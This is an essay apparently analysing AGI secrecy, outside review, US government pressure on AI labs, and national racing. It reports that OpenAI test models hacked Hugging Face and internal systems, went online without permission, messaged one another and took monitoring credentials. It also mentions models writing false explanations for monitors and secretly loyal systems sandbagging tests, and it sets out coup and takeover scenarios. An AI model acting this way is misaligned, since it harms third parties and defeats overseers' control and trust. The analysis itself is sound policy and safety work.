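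But the calculation assumes that when one reviewer misses the flaw, the next is no more likely to miss it. Suppose instead that half of all fatal flaws can't be detected by the methods every reviewer uses, and that each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding any other fatal flaw. A single reviewer still has a 30% chance of finding a fatal flaw, but extra reviewers add much less.

| Reviewers | Chance of finding the flaw if independent | Chance if half the flaws are invisible to all |
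|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 50% |

After the first three reviewers, more people using the same methods would find almost no additional flaws. One person with a new method that caught 30% of the flaws those methods can't detect would help more than thousands of such reviewers, raising the share of flaws found from 50% to 65%.

A few dozen employees of one company probably share many blind spots. They use the same tests and monitoring software, may have helped design the system, and may own shares that would lose value if it had to be scrapped. Outsiders would have fewer of these ties, but they might use the same methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might undermine human control. Companies report alignment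 benchmark scores, but it is hard to know whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Ten thousand outsiders who ran the same benchmarks could all get the same misleading result.

The independence assumption is least realistic for the failures Kokotajlo fears most. A system that can tell when people are testing it could behave well for every reviewer, so his ten thousand researchers, who could only send it requests, might never catch it. Forethought therefore wants auditors to see the inside of the model, its training data and ideally the code used to train it. Far fewer than ten thousand people could have such access without a serious risk of theft, but they would have a better chance of finding flaws that don't show in the system's behaviour.

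More reviewers also produce more false alarms. If each of ten independent reviewers has a 5% chance of reporting a fatal flaw in a sound system, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will. A lab that has investigated several false reports may be slow to act on a true one. So the lab needs a rule, written before the review starts, for what happens when reviewers disagree.

### What happened in July 2026

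An unreleased model can harm people outside the lab, which gives outsiders more reason to demand a say in how the lab tests it. In July 2026, during internal tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face and also reached parts of OpenAI's internal systems. No human had told them to attack anyone, and they were mainly looking for ways to do better in the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release.

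OpenAI had received warnings weeks before the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were using the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about related activity, and the staff on duty decided not to stop the test. When OpenAI opened a security investigation in early July, the people leading it didn't know how the agents had been communicating, although colleagues had seen some of that communication weeks earlier.

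In this case, finding the flaw was easier than reporting it to someone who would act on it. Secrecy would make such reporting harder. Kokotajlo expects AGI companies to divide their staff into groups that know little about one another's work, which protects the secret but also separates people who see a warning from people who could stop the system.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own models. A lab with a secret AGI might have to learn about an escape from its victims, who would not know what had attacked them. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both said, in the weeks after the intrusion, that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

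The incident is weaker evidence for Kokotajlo's prediction that systems will hide their failures. The agents often described their plans and doubts in their written reasoning, which OpenAI could search afterwards. If models write false explanations for their monitors, as Mills's sources say some now do, the next investigation will be harder. The agents also obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, though Axios doesn't report that they used the credentials to disable it. Christiano thinks the attack went almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the models didn't treat humans as obstacles or try to take full control.

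The tests were also unusual because they required the models to attack software, and OpenAI had given the models fewer safeguards than its public products have. The same models might cause much less trouble doing ordinary office work. But a lab with a secret AGI would have to run such dangerous tests to find out what it had built, so secrecy would not avoid the risk.

It is also unclear whether publicity would have prevented the attack. Employees already had the warnings, and the company could have acted on them without telling anyone else. Outside inspectors might have pressed harder, provided they could choose what to inspect. OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate afterwards, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The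 earlier warnings fell outside that week. An outside review that covers only what the company selects can't reliably catch problems the company has overlooked.

### The Omega Team

In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark imagined a group that successfully keeps a powerful AI secret. Nautilus reprinted the story as *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omega Team, a group inside a technology company, builds an AI called Prometheus that is extraordinarily good at programming AI systems. The rest of the staff think the team is decades from success. On a Friday morning, the Omegas tell their families that they are at a corporate retreat and have Prometheus start improving itself. By that night, it is good enough to start earning money.

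At first Prometheus does small paid tasks on an online marketplace under thousands of false names, earning more than $2 for every $1 spent on computing. The Omegas limit this income to about $1 million a day to avoid attention. They then start a media company that sells animated films and series made by Prometheus, with invented suppliers in remote cities. Three months later it is taking in over $100 million a day. When people speculate that the company has a powerful AI, the Omegas spread disinformation. They use shell companies to launch Prometheus's inventions and to buy news channels, and they spend about two years gaining viewers' trust before they begin to change people's opinions. Eventually Prometheus's chosen candidates win elections in country after country, and a charitable alliance controlled by the Omegas becomes, in effect, a world government. Tegmark ends the story without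 revealing what the Omegas plan to do with the world.

Nearly every step of the Omegas' plan depends on other people's ignorance. Viewers trust the news because they don't know who owns it, and voters don't know who picked the candidates. If the Omegas had announced Prometheus in the first week, they might still have become rich, but regulators and rivals would have watched everything they did. The team has good intentions. Its chief executive chose people for their idealism, and they go along with the plan because they believe someone worse will succeed if they don't.

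The takeover in Tegmark's fictional story is probably easier than a real one would be. Prometheus never disobeys, no team member reveals the secret, and no rival builds a similar system for years. If the leading American companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei estimates, another company would have a similar system before the Omegas opened their first news channel.

### How a small group could stage a coup

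Forethought gives three reasons why AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy. First, today's coup leaders need soldiers, officials and workers to obey them, and any of these people can refuse. AI systems that replaced these people could be completely loyal to one person. Second, a company's leader could order AI systems to make their successors secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass this loyalty on to the next, until some of the systems were running weapons for the army. Third, a few people might have exclusive use of AI that is better than any expert at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

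The first two dangers become serious mainly once governments and armies depend on AI. Exclusive access could exist in a secret lab from the beginning. The leaders might hide how capable their system was, even from most of their staff, and a secretly loyal system could deliberately do badly when outsiders tested it. Independent auditors might miss the loyalty because their AI tools were much weaker than the lab's.

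Forethought's analysis concerns systems that surpass the top human experts, so it doesn't fully apply to an AGI that only matches the median professional. Such an AGI could still help build a system that surpasses the experts. Forethought thinks the danger is much greater when one project is far ahead, because rival systems of similar strength can check each other. This is a problem for defenders of secrecy, because a longer lead gives a lab more time for safety work but also gives its leaders more power over everyone else while the lead lasts.

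In a discussion of Kokotajlo's essay, one commenter argued that disclosure wouldn't solve this problem, because whoever chooses a superintelligence's goals holds the power. If the lab informs the president, he can take control, and if it tries to consult the public, he can subvert the process. They added that nobody has a reliable way to combine the preferences of all humanity. This is a good objection to the idea that publicity alone makes AGI democratic, but Kokotajlo claims only that a group is less likely to seize power while others know what it has and are watching. Disclosure has that effect if courts, legislators, rivals and employees learn of the system early enough to resist.

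### Skill, panic and misuse

Good outside reviewers might need months to catch up with a lab's staff, which is a reason to involve some of them before the lab has AGI. Critics can reasonably doubt that outsiders would help much, since the people who built a new system know it best, and few academics have experience with frontier models or enough computing power to study them properly. But that isn't a strong reason to rely on insiders alone, since OpenAI's staff knew their models better than anyone and still misjudged the warnings in June.

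Publicity could also lead to panic or badly drafted laws. According to IBTimes UK, after the November 2026 report on unreleased models, one senator called it indefensible to delay action until the following year, and an activist told the companies to "pull the plug". A hurried law might forbid the tests that reveal a model's dangers, or make a company spend its safety budget on lawyers. A commenter on AI Futures Project's essay estimated a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would do more harm than good to safety spending. This is only a guess, but it implies that public pressure would probably not do net harm, even though the commenter was raising doubts about Kokotajlo's proposals. Secrecy may also only postpone the reaction. If the secret leaks, the public will learn about the AGI and the concealment at the same time, and legislators will have had no time to prepare.

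Misuse is a more serious problem because it grows with the amount of access. If one in a thousand of Kokotajlo's outside researchers had bad intentions or lost control of an account, ten people could use the AGI for harm. The company could limit how much each researcher uses the system and have people use AI to help them check a sample of the conversations. But a researcher testing whether the system will help design a weapon sends it much the same requests as someone who wants the weapon. Removing the system's refusals makes testing more informative, but it also makes misuse easier.

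The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would accept even wider access. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (December 2026), he proposed that no company should use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use the model for at least 90 days. Millions of users would find faults that no team of reviewers would think to look for. But if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, users might discover that too.

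Forethought proposes sharing different abilities with different people. Most abilities can be public, including strategic advice in most cases. Hacking ability should go first to people who protect important systems. Military research should not be shared widely, but several government bodies should oversee it. Employees and auditors should have the AI research ability, so that nobody can use it alone to plant a secret loyalty in an AI system. A lab could follow this plan only if it could reliably separate the abilities of one general system. Otherwise it would have to give dangerous access to a few people it trusted, and tell everyone else that the system exists, what it can do and who is using it.

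## What a government can make a lab do

If a lab plans to show its AGI to a few people it trusts, officials may want to choose those people. In June 2026 the US government caused Anthropic to switch off its two most powerful models, and OpenAI launched its next model to only about 20 companies at officials' request.

Governments can press a lab to withhold its system, hand it over for official use, or build faster. The events of June were about withholding. In a separate dispute over official use, the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its use of Anthropic's Claude. No American order to build faster has become public, but the wish to stay ahead influenced the other policies. In May, President Trump postponed signing an order on model testing because he worried that it could weaken the country's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal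 vetting* (2026).

### The executive order of 2 June

The government was already testing unreleased models before Trump signed the order. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, so every major US developer now took part, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* points out. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers often gave it versions with few or no safeguards. But the agreements are voluntary, so a lab could submit its second-best model without disclosing its best one.

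In the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump told the National Security Agency, the US electronic spy agency, to decide which systems are "covered frontier models" by testing their hacking ability on classified benchmarks. Developers can ask whether a model they are still building qualifies. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

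This framework doesn't suit a secret AGI. The 30 days come before a planned release, and a lab that uses its AGI only internally has no release planned. The test also covers only hacking, so a system that was brilliant at AI research but mediocre at breaking into computers might never qualify.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. Three days later Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal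 and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

The licence requirement covered "deemed exports", which in export law means releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the requirement applied even to the company's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

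Anthropic said the letter didn't explain the danger in any detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. According to the administration, Amazon raised concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

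The legal basis was also unclear. Four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned Lutnick about it on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They understood the letter to be an "is informed" notice, which tells one company privately that it needs an export licence. The rule they cited is meant to keep technology from foreign military intelligence. They asked what evidence there was of that risk, and whether the department had followed the legal process for controlling emerging technologies, which includes public notice and consultation between agencies.

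Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that this kind of letter did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). He also said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. So a US lab can lose the right to share its system in one evening, without a hearing or a published rule.

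Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, and the model returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and computing power to run them. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick said the two weeks were spent working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, though AI researchers use the word differently.

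The same kind of letter could apply to an AGI that no customer has ever used, because it can cover a lab's own foreign staff. Suppose 40 people know about the system and 15 of them are foreign nationals. Under an order like the one of 12 June, those 15 would have to stop working with it that evening. The order would make the system harder to steal, but it would also remove more than a third of the people who might notice that something was wrong with it.

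### OpenAI's 20 customers

Two White House offices, which handle cybersecurity and science policy, asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick also discussed the model with Altman on 24 June. Altman told his staff the same day that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

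The preview began on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of the roughly 20 companies, and that OpenAI had expected a staggered release but not one this strict. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. Altman's memo supports Axios' account.

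The company called the preview a short-term step towards a wider release within weeks, and said this kind of process shouldn't become the default. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," as TechCentral quotes him.

There is a reasonable case for letting officials choose who can use a model whose main danger is hacking. They may know which hospitals and power companies most need to repair their software, and which applicants have links to foreign spies. The case is weaker for AGI, which would give its first users an advantage over their competitors in almost any business, so officials who chose the customers would also be choosing which companies prosper. They could leave out firms that had criticised them. A lab that chose its own customers could abuse this power too, but it wouldn't have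 a government's power to threaten people with prison.

It is hard to say how free OpenAI was to refuse. Anthropic had lost its models twelve days before Altman told his staff, which must have made the request more persuasive. But a source told Axios that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before then, and that officials stepped in because the model had abilities similar to those of Mythos.

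Both companies wanted a fixed procedure instead of case-by-case decisions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised such a procedure, the voluntary framework, but it released neither the document nor the measures it would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still unavailable in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" models, but he did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

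At the July hearing a congressman doubted that the government could compel the next lab to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the voluntary route. A lab that reads this as a threat will submit its models, but it might also conclude that it is safer never to plan a release.

### The Pentagon and Claude

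While the Commerce Department wanted less use of a model, the Pentagon wanted more. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and that September it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's account of the talks, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

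In February 2026 Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems and to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". It had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president power over industry, to force the company to drop its limits. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential.

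Anthropic still refused. On 27 February Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Hegseth formally found on 3 March that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

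The Pentagon used two laws to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so two courts have reached different results. A federal judge in California set aside one designation on 27 August. The law behind it requires a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that a company openly enforcing its contract terms was not an adversary. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), she also found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI.

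On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers a risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, and that Anthropic's motives, which they had no reason to doubt, made no difference. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that the surrounding words, such as "sabotage", limit the law to hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that honestly enforced a restriction officials disliked.

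Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

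If the September ruling stands, it will matter to any lab that trains its AGI to refuse some orders. Under the majority's reading, a system that refused to help with a coup would be a supply chain risk, because the court considers what the supplier does to the product, not why. Kokotajlo's question of whether a system should always obey its company would then also be a question about government contracts.

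Blacklisting a company doesn't give the government its system, however. Anthropic kept its two limits. It says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, but the appeals court noted that its reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the ban. A lab that sells nothing to the government can ignore this pressure unless its other customers are government contractors.

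### Older laws and an unpublished system

The Defense Production Act could apply to an AGI that isn't for sale. It lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of other work, direct materials and facilities to particular uses, and demand information from industry. President Biden used the Act in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) to make developers of the largest models report their training plans, their protection of the weights, and the results of their safety tests, even if they didn't intend to release the model. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois (2026). A president could make the same demand again while the Act's powers are in force, though Congress has to renew most of them periodically. A lab with a secret AGI would then have to disclose it or break the law.

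Using the Act to make the lab hand over the system would be harder. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold to anyone in the past two years. An AGI used only inside the lab fits that exception closely. The rules let the department override the exception, but the lab would probably sue. The same powers could also make a lab go faster, for example by moving its defence work ahead of paying customers or sending it chips that other companies had ordered, though they would be less useful for producing new research ideas.

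Secrecy orders on patents are much easier to avoid, because they apply to inventions in patent applications. A lab that wants to hide how it built AGI wouldn't apply for a patent, since patents normally become public. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office must keep an invention secret if a defence agency decides that publishing it would harm national security, and an inventor who discloses it anyway can go to prison for up to two years. In 1978 the NSA had such an order placed on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, but dropped the order after his university protested.

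The United States has a much stronger secrecy rule for nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as "restricted data" from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen who has never seen a government document. In 1979 the government used the Act to get a preliminary injunction that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, which its author had pieced together largely from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule is compatible with free speech.

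The Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear weapons data even when a private party produces it, but no similar law exists for AI. Ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so officials can't classify a private lab's AGI just because it is dangerous. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but restricted AI data would be hard to define. Nuclear weapons have few uses and need rare materials, while the mathematics of training a model is in thousands of published papers. The existing Act might still apply to some of what an AGI produces. If the system designed a better nuclear weapon, the lab could be holding restricted data even if it hadn't asked for the design.

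Security clearances give officials some influence over a lab that accepts their help. Employees need clearances to receive classified warnings about foreign hackers or to discuss the NSA's classified benchmarks in detail. They have to promise lifelong secrecy about what they learn, and the government can revoke their clearances. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission ended Robert Oppenheimer's career as a government adviser on nuclear weapons by revoking his clearance. That didn't give the government the power to stop him from doing physics, and it can't use clearances today to force a lab to let officials in. But if the safety work on an AGI became classified, officials would decide which of the lab's researchers could take part, and most foreign researchers would be excluded.

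### Chinese labs

The Chinese government has broader legal powers, though outsiders know little about how it uses them on AI labs. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support state intelligence work. A lab couldn't easily challenge a demand under this law in an independent court. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because officials feared the travellers would reveal secrets.

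China's rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, have a gap like the one in Trump's order. They cover services that a company offers to the public in China and exempt systems it only develops or uses internally. A Chinese lab could therefore build AGI without triggering the rules, but if officials asked what it had built, it would find it much harder to refuse to tell them.

### Telling officials first

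A lab that reports its AGI to the government early could get help it badly needs. A government can intercept a foreign spy agency's messages and arrest its agents, which a company can't do even with good security staff. Government testers may also know of attacks the lab hasn't considered. But officials might then forbid the lab to tell anyone else, decide who may use the system, or demand it for purposes the team thinks are wrong.

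A lab that stays silent still faces these risks, because officials may find out anyway. In June the warning about Fable 5 came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models. Employees or the companies that supply the lab's computing power could also report a secret system.

Suppose a lab believes it has a 30% chance of losing control of its AGI to the government if it reports the system early, and a 60% chance if officials discover it themselves. Staying silent gives the lab a better chance of keeping control only if the chance of discovery is below 50%. More than two dozen people talked to Mills about unreleased models, so most labs shouldn't be confident that the chance is that low. This calculation also includes only the lab's losses. If the team is wrong about the system's safety, the public might be better off with the government in control, or worse off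 if officials want to use the system in a hurry.

A government order could quickly stop a lab from consulting foreign experts. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours of Lutnick's letter. A lab that wants researchers abroad or several parties in Congress to know that the AGI exists would therefore be wise to tell them when it tells the White House. A lab that feared an order could also put the weights online before it arrived, because US export rules generally don't apply to software that anyone can freely download. That would be worse, because it would keep the system out of government control by giving it to everyone, including the people the order was meant to stop.

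## How a national race can override safety concerns

Officials who learn that an American lab has AGI might want the lab to work faster. Suppose the lab tells the White House it needs six months to check whether the system is safe, and the president's advisers think China is five months behind. The president might press the lab to cut the checks short, even if his own officials had delayed its products over safety concerns a few months earlier.

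A government may hope that AGI, or the superintelligence that AGI helps to build, will give it a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined as enough technological superiority to achieve complete world domination. It will also fear a rival getting that advantage, and it can't easily check whether a rival that promises to hold back is doing so. Aguirre (2025) claims in *Keep the Future Human* that governments talk publicly about economic and scientific leadership but privately see AGI as a possible military revolution on the scale of nuclear weapons.

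*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma before arguing against it. The dilemma scores each outcome for each state, and only the order of the scores matters. If both states hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, because 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0. Both therefore race and get 2, although both could have had 3.

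### The case for a national race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected recursive self-improvement to compress many years of progress into a short period, so that a lead of months could become an overwhelming military advantage. He feared that if China got there first, it could make its form of government permanent and impose it on everyone else.

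Like Bostrom, Aschenbrenner argued that a large lead leaves time for safety work. Once the United States was clearly winning, it could offer other countries a share of the benefits and a common safety regime. He thought American labs first had to protect their secrets much better, because a stolen model would wipe out the lead.

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It proposed long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority for their supplies. A lab in such a programme would have more chips and money, but its customer, the government, would want results before China had them.

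Supporters of racing can add that delay might not improve safety much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that alignment researchers may need powerful AI systems, both to study and to help solve the alignment problem. If so, slowing AI development would also slow alignment research.

A state can rationally race even when it sees a serious risk of disaster. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) opposes racing but gives an example in which the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it waits, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one and dominate, which it considers just as bad. It therefore builds, because that is less risky. People elsewhere might prefer that it waited, since most of them would survive Chinese domination and might not survive an uncontrolled superintelligence.

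### Doubts inside the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which the commission chose as its model, began largely because physicists feared a German atomic bomb. It is a historical example of what happens to safety concerns in a national race, including after the reason for the race disappears.

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered physicists at Berkeley to discuss how to design an atomic bomb. Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing heat that would make more nuclei fuse until the whole atmosphere burned. Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who directed the project's research in Chicago. According to Katzke and Futerman, Compton later said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. Compton told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that the work would have stopped if the odds of disaster had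 been above about three in a million, and that the calculations came out slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who did the early calculations, rejected this story and said ignition had been impossible.

The danger depended on whether burning air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost it as radiation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller found that the losses were always greater. But at temperatures far beyond those of any bomb then planned, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, and they recommended further work. Their report is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the first test.

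The physicists took the danger seriously and judged it correctly, but nobody outside the project could check their work. A later fusion calculation was wrong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

The race with Germany turned out to be one-sided. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that German scientists were nowhere near building an atomic bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the team's chief scientist, remarked to an army officer that the United States would no longer need to use its own. Goudsmit recalled the officer replying that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that his laboratory had never pushed harder to speed up its work than in the months between Germany's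 surrender and the bombing of Hiroshima.

The Manhattan Project continued partly because the United States was still at war with Japan, and its leaders had discussed a Japanese target as early as May 1943. But many of the scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, asked to leave when he heard that the Germans had given up on building one. In a 1985 essay, he wrote that security officers accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. They let him leave on Christmas Eve 1944 on condition that he didn't tell his colleagues why. He is usually described as the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds. According to Rotblat, others stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, hoped it would save American lives, or worried about their careers.

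In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck sent the government a report on how to reveal the atomic bomb. The Franck Report opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of many countries. It warned that an arms race would begin by the morning after the first demonstration unless the world agreed to control nuclear weapons. If the government thought such an agreement unlikely, the report advised keeping the bomb secret for as long as possible to lengthen the American lead.

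A panel of four scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. On 17 July, the day after the first test, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition until 1 August, and Truman apparently never saw it before Hiroshima.

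Not all the Chicago scientists agreed with the petition. In a poll of 150 of them that July, 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way would end the war most effectively. Another 46% chose a "military demonstration" in Japan, which might have meant bombing a city, followed by a new chance to surrender. Most of the rest wanted a demonstration without an attack. Only three people wanted to keep the bomb secret and not use it.

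### What carries over to AGI

A national AGI project could outlive its original purpose, as the Manhattan Project did. If American spies found that China was years behind, the project would still have contracts, staff who wanted to see the result, and officials with other uses for it. Its leaders would also control how objections reached the president, as General Leslie Groves did at the Manhattan Project.

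An employee of a private lab has more freedom than Rotblat had. She can resign, give her reasons and talk to a reporter, as many of Mills's sources did. If the government took over the lab or classified its work, she could lose much of that freedom.

Whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere was a much easier problem than alignment. It was one question about known physics, and the Manhattan Project physicists could work on it before exploding anything. Nobody has a comparable calculation for whether an AGI will stay under control. A lab that cites those physicists as a precedent for trusting its own experts would need a method as reliable as theirs.

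The harm from delay was also clearer in 1945, when soldiers and civilians were dying every day. In peacetime, any estimate of the harm from waiting six months depends on guesses about what a rival will do. Those guesses have more basis than the fear of Germany did in 1944, because Chinese labs release strong models and are probably only months behind. But a country can be that close without trying to build superintelligence first.

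### Turning the argument for racing against itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind a race to superintelligence: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that anyone who believes both should be afraid to race.

If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear weapons, China would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. Chinese leaders wouldn't attack if they didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing either. The United States could try to hide the project, but China would probably notice the data centres and their electricity use. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but it would expect that only in a very close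 race, in which the United States had no time to spare for safety.

Better security could keep Chinese spies from stealing the research and erasing the United States' lead, but an attack may then look like China's only way to stop the project.

If the assumption of a decisive advantage is correct, loss of control is also more likely. Rivals could keep up with gradual improvements, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in capability. Methods for controlling a weaker system might then fail before anyone could replace them. Whoever controlled a system that could overpower foreign armies could also use it against their own government.

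Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts the text.) If *q* is the probability that the rival will hold back, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is therefore better when *q* is more than 1/9, or about 11%, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma racing is better whatever the value of *q*.

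The result depends heavily on the value of 10 for mutual restraint, which is only an illustration. If that value were 3, each state would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back. The argument is also weaker against someone who wants the United States to stay generally ahead in AI but doesn't expect a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman treat staying generally ahead as a separate policy from racing to superintelligence.

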